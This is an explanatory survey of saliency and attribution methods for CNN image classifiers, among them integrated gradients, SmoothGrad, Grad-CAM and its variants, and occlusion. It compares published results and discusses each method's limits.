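A black reference image may still be unlike anything the network saw in training. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses a CNN-derived representation of tissue slides, where an all-zero reference may carry an unintended meaning. For a slide with a tumour, it instead recommends a reference made of patches from tumour-free slides. The resulting map shows what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is probably closer to what a pathologist wants to know.

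Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a general rule for networks that choose between two classes. ("Baseline" is the usual term for the reference image.) They recommend a reference with three properties:

- It lies on the decision boundary, where the network gives each class a probability of 0.5.
- It resembles the training data.
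- It is the closest such point to the image being explained.

The method searches for the closest point on the decision boundary because a line from a distant one may cross the boundary several times, and each crossing adds gradients that have little to do with the image. It finds boundary points by stepping towards randomly chosen examples of whichever class currently has the lower probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5.

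This advice conflicts with Sundararajan and colleagues' preference for a reference with a score near zero, because the two references are used to explain different things. If an image has a probability of 0.99, contributions measured from a reference on the decision boundary, at 0.5, add up to 0.49 and explain what tipped the decision. Contributions measured from a black image with a probability near zero explain almost the whole 0.99.

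The evidence for the 2025 guidelines is also limited. Morasso and colleagues tested them only on synthetic data, the most complex being 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. ImageNet photographs have 1,000 possible labels and therefore many boundaries, and the nearest boundary point may look identical to the photograph. Requiring the reference to resemble the training data is meant to keep it meaningful, but that resemblance is much harder to check for photographs than for clusters of synthetic points.

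The choice of reference image can matter as much as the method. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images scored 0.156 with a black reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The score is based on restoring and deleting the highlighted pixels, and higher is better. A map is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce without a stated reference.

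### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps look grainy, and saturation doesn't explain why. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with one piece for each combination of active and inactive units. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at its edges. A deep network has so many pieces that a tiny change to the image can cross several of them.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient at one pixel as they moved from a photograph to a slightly noisier copy. The two looked identical to a person, and the network labelled every image in between correctly, but the gradient changed sharply. They concluded that an average over nearby images would be more meaningful than the gradient at any single one. SmoothGrad estimates that average by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the resulting maps:

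M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ g(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a grid of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As n grows, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the score, and it also matches a form of LIME.

Using more copies only makes the estimate of the average more precise. The random error falls with the square root of the number of copies, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50. The noise level determines which average the method estimates. With too little noise the map remains grainy, and with too much it describes images that no longer resemble the photograph. In their tests on Inception, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, although the best level varied from image to image.

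SmoothGrad doesn't reliably solve saturation. In the one-input example, noise of 15% on a range from 0 to 2 means a standard deviation of 0.3. If x = 2, fewer than one noisy copy in 2,000 would fall below 1, where the gradient isn't zero, so averaging over 50 copies would almost certainly give x a value of 0. If x = 1.1, about 37% of the copies would fall below 1, and x would get a value of about 0.37.

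Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. Noise of 15% pushes a pixel with a value of 250 out of 255 above 255 about 45% of the time, and the network never saw such values in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining grain in SmoothGrad maps to these samples, and estimates their share at up to 12.6%. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that different noise settings can produce inconsistent maps, and proposes a way to set a standard level.

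Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye in a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But coherence only makes a map look plausible, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a grainy map may be central to the network's decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, note that ReLU networks do sometimes rely on individual pixels. If a method smooths these pixels away, its clearer map describes a slightly different network.

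### Maps that change while the label stays the same

If the gradient varies this much between similar images, two photographs that look the same and get the same label can have very different maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small CNN, had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. For the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average.

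The maps look more stable than that figure suggests. Random changes reshuffled the top pixels locally but did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape. Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck without changing the label. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, as expected of a method that averages over many images.

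Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made maps match a target they chose, such as the map of a different photograph. This worked for six methods on VGG-16, including integrated gradients, guided back-propagation and LRP. All the labels stayed the same, and the network's outputs barely changed.

They explain this by the shape of the surface formed by all images with a given class score. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface curves sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way, so the map changes even though the score stays the same. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface. In a ReLU network, the surface has creases where its linear pieces meet, and the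 curvature at a crease is infinite.

Rounding off the creases should therefore make the maps more stable. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus, but only while computing the map:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β makes the curve rounder. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as z passes zero, whereas with β = 1 the slope rises gradually, from 0.38 at z = −0.5 to 0.62 at z = 0.5. In tests, lowering β brought the manipulated maps back towards the originals, and values around 1 worked well.

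SmoothGrad had a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single-layer network, softplus gives the same result as averaging over infinitely many noisy copies if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they found only that the maps look alike. Softplus takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. Both methods made manipulation substantially harder but didn't rule it out.

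Ghorbani and colleagues point out that an unstable gradient map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of the two images. The instability is in the network, but it still limits what a single map can support, because a claim about why the network recognises a truck shouldn't depend on noise too faint to see.

### XRAI

Integrated gradients can also give individual pixels misleading scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues built two-pixel functions whose output is 1 when both pixels equal 127 and drops sharply if either one changes. Both pixels matter equally at that point, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, because the line from the reference passes through values far from the peak. The two scores still added up to the full change in output, so Kapishnikov and colleagues ranked regions by their total scores instead of ranking pixels.

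Their method, XRAI, first divides the image into segments of similar colour. It does this six times, with settings that produce anything from small patches to large areas, so the segments overlap and the result depends less on any one division. It also widens each segment by 5 pixels so that it includes the edges around it. XRAI then computes integrated gradients from black and white references and builds up a region step by step:

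1. For each remaining segment, add up the contributions of the pixels that the region doesn't yet contain, and divide by the number of those pixels.
2. Add the segment with the highest result, called its attribution density.
3. Repeat until the region covers the image or no segments remain.

Suppose segment A has 100 pixels with a total contribution of 5, B has 400 pixels with a total of 8, and C has 200 pixels with a total of 6. Their densities are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, so A goes in first. If 80 of C's pixels lie inside A and account for 4.4 of C's total, C's remaining 120 pixels contribute only 1.6, a density of about 0.013, so B goes in next. The order in which segments enter gives the heat map.

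Adding up contributions also lets positive and negative values cancel. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, many of the dog's pixels have large gradients for "cat", because changing the dog changes the probability of "cat". The integrated gradients for "cat" within a box around the dog add up to a negative number, so XRAI selects the dog's regions late.

However, completeness guarantees only the total for the whole image, so a region's total can differ from the effect of adding that region alone. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), x₁ receives all the attribution, but adding x₁ to a black image leaves the output at 0 because x₂ is still 0. A high-density region is therefore a good candidate for a sufficient region, but only a test on the altered image can confirm that it is sufficient.

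Kapishnikov and colleagues ran such a test by starting with a blurred photograph and sharpening the highest-ranked areas first. They measured how quickly the class's probability recovered as the image's compressed file size grew. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects.

| Method | Recovery, ResNet-50 | Recovery, Inception | Match with object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.836 |
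| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients, four random references | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.709 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.710 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.480 | – |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 | – |
| Random ranking | 0.445 | 0.278 | – |

XRAI clearly beat the pixel-level maps. Kapishnikov and colleagues write that it also outperformed all the other methods, but Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on ResNet-50. XRAI's large lead over pixel-level maps may be partly due to the use of file size as the measure, since scattered sharp pixels compress poorly. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size over area because area penalises connected regions. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients with a black reference did no better than the plain gradient.

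### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

SmoothGrad outperformed integrated gradients in recent tests. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the most important pixel fell on the object in 56% of cases for the plain gradient, 64% for integrated gradients with a black reference and 79% for SmoothGrad. A second test altered the highlighted pixels. The methods scored 5.91, 5.83 and 5.17 in the same order, where lower is better, so integrated gradients were barely better than the plain gradient at finding pixels that affect the output. On a measure of how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, they scored 1.45, 1.20 and 0.74.

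*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, likewise finds that integrated gradients often score low on faithfulness, while SmoothGrad scores relatively high. It also warns that some methods do well when a test removes the most important pixels first but badly when it removes the least important first.

Methods that hide regions of the image can do better than either kind of averaging. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), methods such as RISE, which hides many random parts of the image, compared favourably with gradient methods on CNNs. Filtering fine-grained noise out of the gradients raised integrated gradients' score on ResNet-50 from 0.374 to 0.407, which suggests that noise causes some of the gradient methods' weakness.

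*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses noisy copies of an image to guarantee which highlighted pixels will stay highlighted when the image changes slightly. LRP and RISE gave the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. Plain gradient maps computed at the network's final layer located objects little better than chance, but deleting their guaranteed pixels still sharply reduced the network's confidence.

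Rankings among the path methods depend on the reference image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also tested Guided Integrated Gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the network. The guided version scored higher than the original with a black reference (0.254 against 0.156) but lower with a blurred one (0.288 against 0.304). The paper's own method, which follows a path from coarse structure to fine detail, scored highest with both of these references but second to the guided version when the reference was the average colour.

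## Stopping the gradient at the last convolutional layer

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image makes the map less grainy but takes many extra passes through the network. Another way to reduce the grain, with less computation, is to stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and use that layer's feature maps to locate the evidence.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons for choosing the last convolutional layer. The layer's feature maps respond to large patterns, such as parts of an object, that help distinguish classes. They also keep rough positional information, which the fully connected layers that follow in many networks lose by mixing values from all positions.

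### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a particularly simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and one fully connected layer turns these averages into class scores. Let Aₖ(p) be the value of feature map k at position p, Z the number of positions, and wₖ the weight from map k to the class in question. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

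S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p) = (1/Z) Σₚ M(p), with M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

M is the class activation map. The average of its cells is the class score, so each cell shows how much its position contributed. Computing M requires only the weights and one forward pass, with no gradient. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

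Popular networks of the time, such as AlexNet and VGG, ended in several fully connected layers, so CAM did not apply to them. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. This raised VGG's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%. The maps also explain the rebuilt network, which may use different evidence from the original.

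To test localisation, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected area above 20% of the map's maximum. With five guesses per image, their rebuilt GoogLeNet had an error of 43.0% on the validation images, compared with 50.6% for plain gradient maps from the original network. On the test images, a hand-made rule for choosing boxes lowered the error from 42.9% to 37.1%. When trained on marked object locations, AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and GoogLeNet 26.7%.

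### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM removes the need to rebuild the network by using gradients in place of the weights wₖ:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Send the gradient of the class score back to that layer, which gives gₖ(p) = ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) for every map and position.
3. Average each map's gradients over all positions to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ gₖ(p).
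4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero: L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p)).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, filling in the values between cells by interpolation.

The ReLU in step 4 leaves out positions that lower the score, because these often belong to other classes in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation was worse without it. They also reverse the sign of the gradient to map regions whose removal should raise the score.

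In networks with global average pooling, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, gₖ(p) equals wₖ/Z at every position. The averaging in step 3 therefore changes nothing, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM after rescaling.

### What enlargement hides

For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells in VGG and 7 by 7 in a standard ResNet. Each cell of a 7 by 7 map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so enlarging the map to the input size turns 49 values into 50,176. Interpolation produces a smooth blob whose edge contains no information about the object's edge. The map also cannot show whether the network used a cat's stripes or its outline when both fall within the same few cells.

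Enlargement also assumes that each cell depends on the pixels beneath it. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested this by repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to bring the activations in one cell to zero. The pixels that changed show what the cell depended on. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet101 depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, but others depended on much of the body and the background. In the deeper of the paper's face-recognition networks, cells along the top edge depended mostly on pixels in the middle of the face.

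They conclude that such methods are unreliable. They illustrate the displacement with one ImageNet photograph and one face, which shows that it happens but not how common it is. Even so, a bright patch on a Grad-CAM map may show where a decisive cell is without showing where the decisive pixels are.

### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localisation task with VGG-16. With one guess per image, its error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient and 57.2% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better, at 45.1% against 46.4%. A wrong label also counts as an error in this task, and the rebuilt network that CAM requires mislabelled more images (33.4% against 30.4% with one guess). Among correctly labelled images, CAM's boxes were wrong slightly less often, about 36% of the time against 38%, so Grad-CAM's main advantage was that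 it didn't require changing the classifier.

Two experiments with crowd workers tested guided Grad-CAM, the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided back-propagation map. In the first, 43 workers saw maps made from photographs containing two kinds of object and were asked which kind each map showed. They were right 61.2% of the time with guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided back-propagation alone.

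In the second experiment, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks had labelled correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided back-propagation. People could pick the better network fairly well even from guided back-propagation maps, which barely depend on the class, so this trust experiment is weak evidence that the maps were faithful.

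Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion maps, which record how much the score changes when a patch covers each part of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided back-propagation. Even the highest of these is low if both kinds of map are supposed to find the same regions.

A practical case gives better support. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each, but it reached only 82% accuracy on new images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model was relying on gender. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team tested this explanation by adding female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy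 rose to 90%.

One limit of Grad-CAM maps is that a clear map for a class does not mean the network considered that class likely. In another example from the Grad-CAM paper, a photograph of a dog and a cat was altered so that VGG-16 was over 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The probability of "boxer" (the dog) fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still located the dog. The paper presents this result as a strength.

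### When averaging erases the evidence

The averaging in step 3 is harmless after global average pooling, but it can fail when the gradient differs from one position to another. Suppose a 2 by 2 feature map has these activations and gradients:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient × activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

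The average gradient is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the top-left activation of 2 by this weight and gets −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the map is blank. If a single fully connected layer follows, though, the top-left cell adds 2 to the class score. Its positive gradient is outweighed in the average by three negative gradients from cells with no activation.

Averaging the gradients can also highlight a cell that lowered the class score. Suppose the top-left and bottom-right cells of a 2×2 feature map both have an activation of 2, with gradients of 3 and −1, and the other two gradients are 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 1, even though the top-left cell added 6 to the score and the bottom-right cell subtracted 2.

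Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

H(p) = Σₖ gₖ(p) Aₖ(p)

This method applies gradient × input to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If exactly one fully connected layer follows those maps, the class score is a weighted sum of their values plus a bias, and the gradients are the weights. The cells of the map H then add up exactly to the score minus the bias.

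HiResCAM's guarantee covers only some networks. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is exact for it. HiResCAM also loses its guarantee at earlier layers. On a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is as exact as HiResCAM. In Zhang and Günther's ImageNet tests, the two methods had the same overlap with the marked objects, 38.76%. The guarantee applies to cells of the feature map. Draelos and Carin describe it in terms of image locations, which is accurate only to the extent that each cell depends on the pixels beneath it.

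The difference matters most in networks that keep separate weights for each position, as many face-recognition networks do. Zhang and Günther compared Grad-CAM with a version that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, using three such networks under eight test conditions. They deleted or restored the highlighted pixels and measured how well the networks matched faces. The cell-by-cell version did better in every comparison. For faces with glasses, the deepest network's average accuracy as pixels were restored was 90.1% with the cell-by-cell version and 77.9% with Grad-CAM.

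Draelos and Carin also show that people may prefer the less accurate map. They modified ResNet-34 so that a single fully connected layer followed its feature maps, which makes HiResCAM exact, and showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For most of the 20 classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of judgements rated Grad-CAM more focused and 13% rated HiResCAM more focused. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped more with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1%). If the network partly used the background, a map that stays on the sofa is less faithful even though it looks more plausible.

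### Other ways to use the gradients

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different weakness of the average. Suppose three feature maps of 80 cells respond to three parts of an object, covering 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 on those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost disappears from the map. The same happens to the smaller of two dogs if they activate different feature maps.

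Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and adjusts for how much of each map is active. Its general formula contains second and third derivatives, but these reduce to powers of the ordinary gradient in a ReLU network if the method starts from the exponential of the class score. Up to a factor that all the maps share, the weight is then

wₖ = Σₚ ReLU(gₖ(p)) / (2 + gₖ(p) Tₖ)

where Tₖ is the total activation of map k. If the active cells all have a value of 1, the three weights in the example become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The largest is now less than twice the smallest, instead of 7.5 times.

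On ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its map, leaving only the highlighted areas bright. VGG-16's confidence fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. Broader maps tend to do better on this measure because they leave more of the photograph visible. In a study with 13 people and 250 images, Grad-CAM++ received 110 points and Grad-CAM 56, while 84 went to "same". But the participants chose the map that best described the object, so the study measured how plausible the maps looked to people.

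LayerCAM, from 2021, works cell by cell like HiResCAM but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. In the example where one cell added 6 and another subtracted 2, it gives 6 and 0. This avoids the averaging failure, but LayerCAM cannot show where evidence against the class in one feature map cancelled evidence for it in another. In guided Grad-CAM, the highlighted area is specific to the class, but the fine lines inside it are not, because they come from guided back-propagation.

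### Replacing gradients with measured changes

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object to gradient weights altogether, partly because of saturation. They also give an example in which Grad-CAM assigned three feature maps weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they kept only the area of the image that each map highlighted, the map with the largest weight raised the class's output least.

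Score-CAM weights each feature map by measuring the class's output when the network sees mainly the regions that map highlights. It enlarges the map to image size, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, which fades out everything the map does not highlight. The weight is the class's output for this faded photograph minus its output for a blank reference image, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. As in Grad-CAM, the final map is the weighted sum of the feature maps after a ReLU. The method needs one forward pass per feature map (512 for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50) and no backward pass.

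The choice between score and probability matters here too. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, weights based on the score highlighted both animals for the class "tiger cat", while weights based on the probability highlighted only the cat. Wang and colleagues therefore use the probability.

"Score-CAM: Score-Weighted Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks" tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the half of the pixels that each map ranked highest. VGG-16's confidence fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test favors Score-CAM, which chooses its weights in much the same way, by multiplying the image by a map and checking how much of the output remains.

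Ablation-CAM (2020) changes the network's internal values instead of the input image. It sets one feature map to zero, recomputes the class score, and weights that map by the fractional drop in the score. This measures how necessary the feature map is, whereas Score-CAM measures roughly how sufficient the map's region is. *FD-CAM* (2022) describes changes to the input and changes to the model as two forms of perturbation, and combines score-based weights with gradient-based ones.

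Both methods are partly sensitivity-based, since their weights come from measured changes in the output. But they still build the final map from the network's feature maps, so they need access to its internals and are limited to the feature maps' coarse resolution.

They also keep a single weight per feature map. In the first 2 by 2 example, if that map supplies the whole score, removing it lowers the score from 2 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of 1 and correctly highlights the top-left cell. In the example with contributions of 6 and −2, the score drops from 4 to 0 and the weight is again 1, so both cells get a value of 2. Measuring the output change corrects a wrong weight, but it cannot separate cells with opposite effects within one map.

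### Combining layers for a finer map

Earlier layers have finer grids, often 56 by 56 cells, but their maps are noisy and depend less on the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces RefineCAM, a method that combines maps from early and later layers. It computes a map at an early layer and at several later ones, enlarges them all to image size, and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so only pixels with high values at every layer stay bright. With one late map and one early map, for example, a pixel with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72, while a pixel with 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.08.

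Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a composite score that is higher when a map is compact and stable and correctly shows which pixels affect the output. The table gives the average score for three CNNs, before and after refinement. Shapley-CAM is a variant that takes its weights from game theory.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
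| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Shapley-CAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 |
| DeepLIFT (no refinement) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

On all three networks, refinement helped four of the five methods but made guided Grad-CAM worse. On VGG11, DeepLIFT beat every refined map. Scores varied widely between photographs, with standard deviations of around 0.3.

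Part of the gain may come simply from highlighting a smaller area, since multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 shrinks the highlighted region. A smaller test by Domeniconi and colleagues supports this. On 100 photographs, they compared multiplication with the geometric mean, which is a root of the same product and so ranks the pixels in the same order. Refined Grad-CAM++ still scored 0.63 with multiplication and 0.57 with the geometric mean, a difference that cannot come from finding better pixels.

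Because the maps are multiplied, no early map can restore a region that the late map misses, perhaps because the decisive cell lies away from the pixels it depends on. The "before" scores in the table also come from the early layer, where these methods are weakest, so the gains do not show that RefineCAM beats an ordinary map from the last layer.

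## Covering one region at a time

Occlusion needs only the image and the network's output, unlike Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a CNN recognises the object in a photograph or relies on the object's surroundings.

### The sliding grey square

Occlusion works in four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the output for the class in question.
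2. Cover one square region R with grey, run the altered photograph through the network, and record the drop, S(x) − S(hide(R)).
3. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the whole photograph.
4. Draw the drops as a heat map, either at the positions of the squares or by giving each pixel the average drop for the squares that covered it.

Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class instead of its score, so a drop in their maps could mean either that the correct class had lost evidence or that another class had gained it. They also recorded the winning label at each position, which helps distinguish the two cases.

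They published three examples. In the first, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the label to "tennis ball". In the second, the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a car's wheel, although the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car. In the third, which contained faces and a dog, the strongest feature map responded to the faces, but the output depended on the dog. The most active feature map therefore does not always determine the label.

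Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects. Their examples show that the network used the objects, but they are weaker evidence that it did not use the surroundings, because a small square leaves most of the background in view wherever it is placed. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues later found that AlexNet, a modified version of which Zeiler and Fergus had used, seemed to rely on the sky when it recognised a balloon.

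### Cost, patch size and step

On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction. The map takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, plus one for the original image, compared with two passes for a gradient map.

The step determines how finely the map samples the image. A step of 32 pixels needs 49 passes but produces a 7 by 7 grid, as coarse as a ResNet's last feature maps. A step of 1 pixel needs 37,249 passes. With a step of 8 pixels, the value for a pixel near the centre is the average of the results from 16 overlapping squares, while the value for a corner pixel comes from one, so the map is less reliable at the edges.

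If the square is large, the map will be coarse even when the square moves in small steps. Suppose the network depends on an eye 10 pixels wide, and the output falls only when the square covers the whole eye. A 32-pixel square that covers the eye can extend up to 22 pixels past it on either side, so the squares that lower the output cover a strip 54 pixels wide. Averaging makes the strip fade towards its edges, but it remains much wider than the eye. A 5-pixel square could never cover the whole eye, so the map would miss it.

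Zintgraf and colleagues compared patch sizes on AlexNet, using a more elaborate replacement than grey. To their surprise, replacing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but it was hard to tell whether such small changes counted for or against the class. Larger patches gave smoother maps, and very large ones gave blurry maps. They settled on a patch size of 10 pixels. Removing a group of pixels can have an effect that removing each pixel separately does not, so the maps for large patches were not simply averages of the maps for small ones.

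In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) also tested the step size, for a related method that classifies each patch by itself. Large steps produced sawtooth edges, while steps of 1 to 5 pixels gave nearly the same map. They recommend a patch of 20 pixels but note that the best patch size depends on the size of the object.

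### Prediction difference analysis

A grey square removes what was in a region but also adds a grey square to the picture. Prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008 and Zintgraf and colleagues adapted to CNNs, instead asks what the network would predict if it did not know the region's contents. It fills the region with many possible contents v and averages the predictions, giving likelier contents more weight:

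p(c | x without R) = Σᵥ p(v | surroundings of R) · p(c | x with v in R)

The sum has far too many terms to compute, so Zintgraf and colleagues draw 10 samples of v and average the class's probability over them. They then compare the result with the original prediction on a logarithmic scale:

WE(R) = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without R), where odds = p/(1 − p)

WE stands for "weight of evidence". If replacing a region lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, and the weight of evidence is log₂ 6, or about 2.6. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 gives about 3.3, so a small change in a very confident prediction can score higher than a large change in a less confident one. Gu and Tresp use the plain difference in probability, which would reverse this ranking.

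The original method assumed each feature was independent of the others. For images, this means replacing a patch with one from the same position in other photographs, so a patch of sky might be replaced with fur or brickwork. Zintgraf and colleagues condition the samples on the surroundings because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. They place a 14-pixel window around each 10-pixel patch and sample the patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the 2-pixel border. In their examples, conditioning concentrated the maps more on the object. Without it, the map for a saxophone gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

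Conditioning also changes what the map measures. As Zintgraf and colleagues explain, a region now scores highly only if the network relies on it and its surroundings don't predict it. A patch in the middle of a zebra's flank may score low even if the network relies on the stripes, because a good model will fill the patch with more stripes. Sarpong and Commey note that conditional and unconditional replacement agree only when features are independent, so the choice between them matters for almost any photograph.

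The maps are signed, so they show which regions count for a class and which count against it. In a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face counted for the label and parts of its body counted against it, probably because they resembled the runner-up, "white wolf". The maps also depend on which output is chosen, as gradients do. For an elephant, the class scores of three similar elephant classes gave similar maps, but their probabilities gave different maps, in which the ears distinguished the classes.

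This method is slow. Moving a 10-pixel patch one pixel at a time gives 46,225 positions, and taking 10 samples at each requires 462,250 forward passes. On a graphics processor, one image took Zintgraf and colleagues an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

### Choosing a replacement value

A CNN's filters need a number at every position, so covering a region means replacing its pixels with other values. Every replacement removes some of the region's properties and keeps others or adds new ones.

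| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or the average colour | Colour, texture and shape inside the region | A flat patch with sharp edges |
| Black | The same | A flat patch that may look like a shadow, a hole or a dark object |
| Blur | Fine detail | The region's colours and rough shapes |
| Noise | Colour, texture and shape | A strong, fine-grained texture that few photographs contain |
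| Generated content | Details that the surroundings don't predict | Realistic content, possibly including the object itself |

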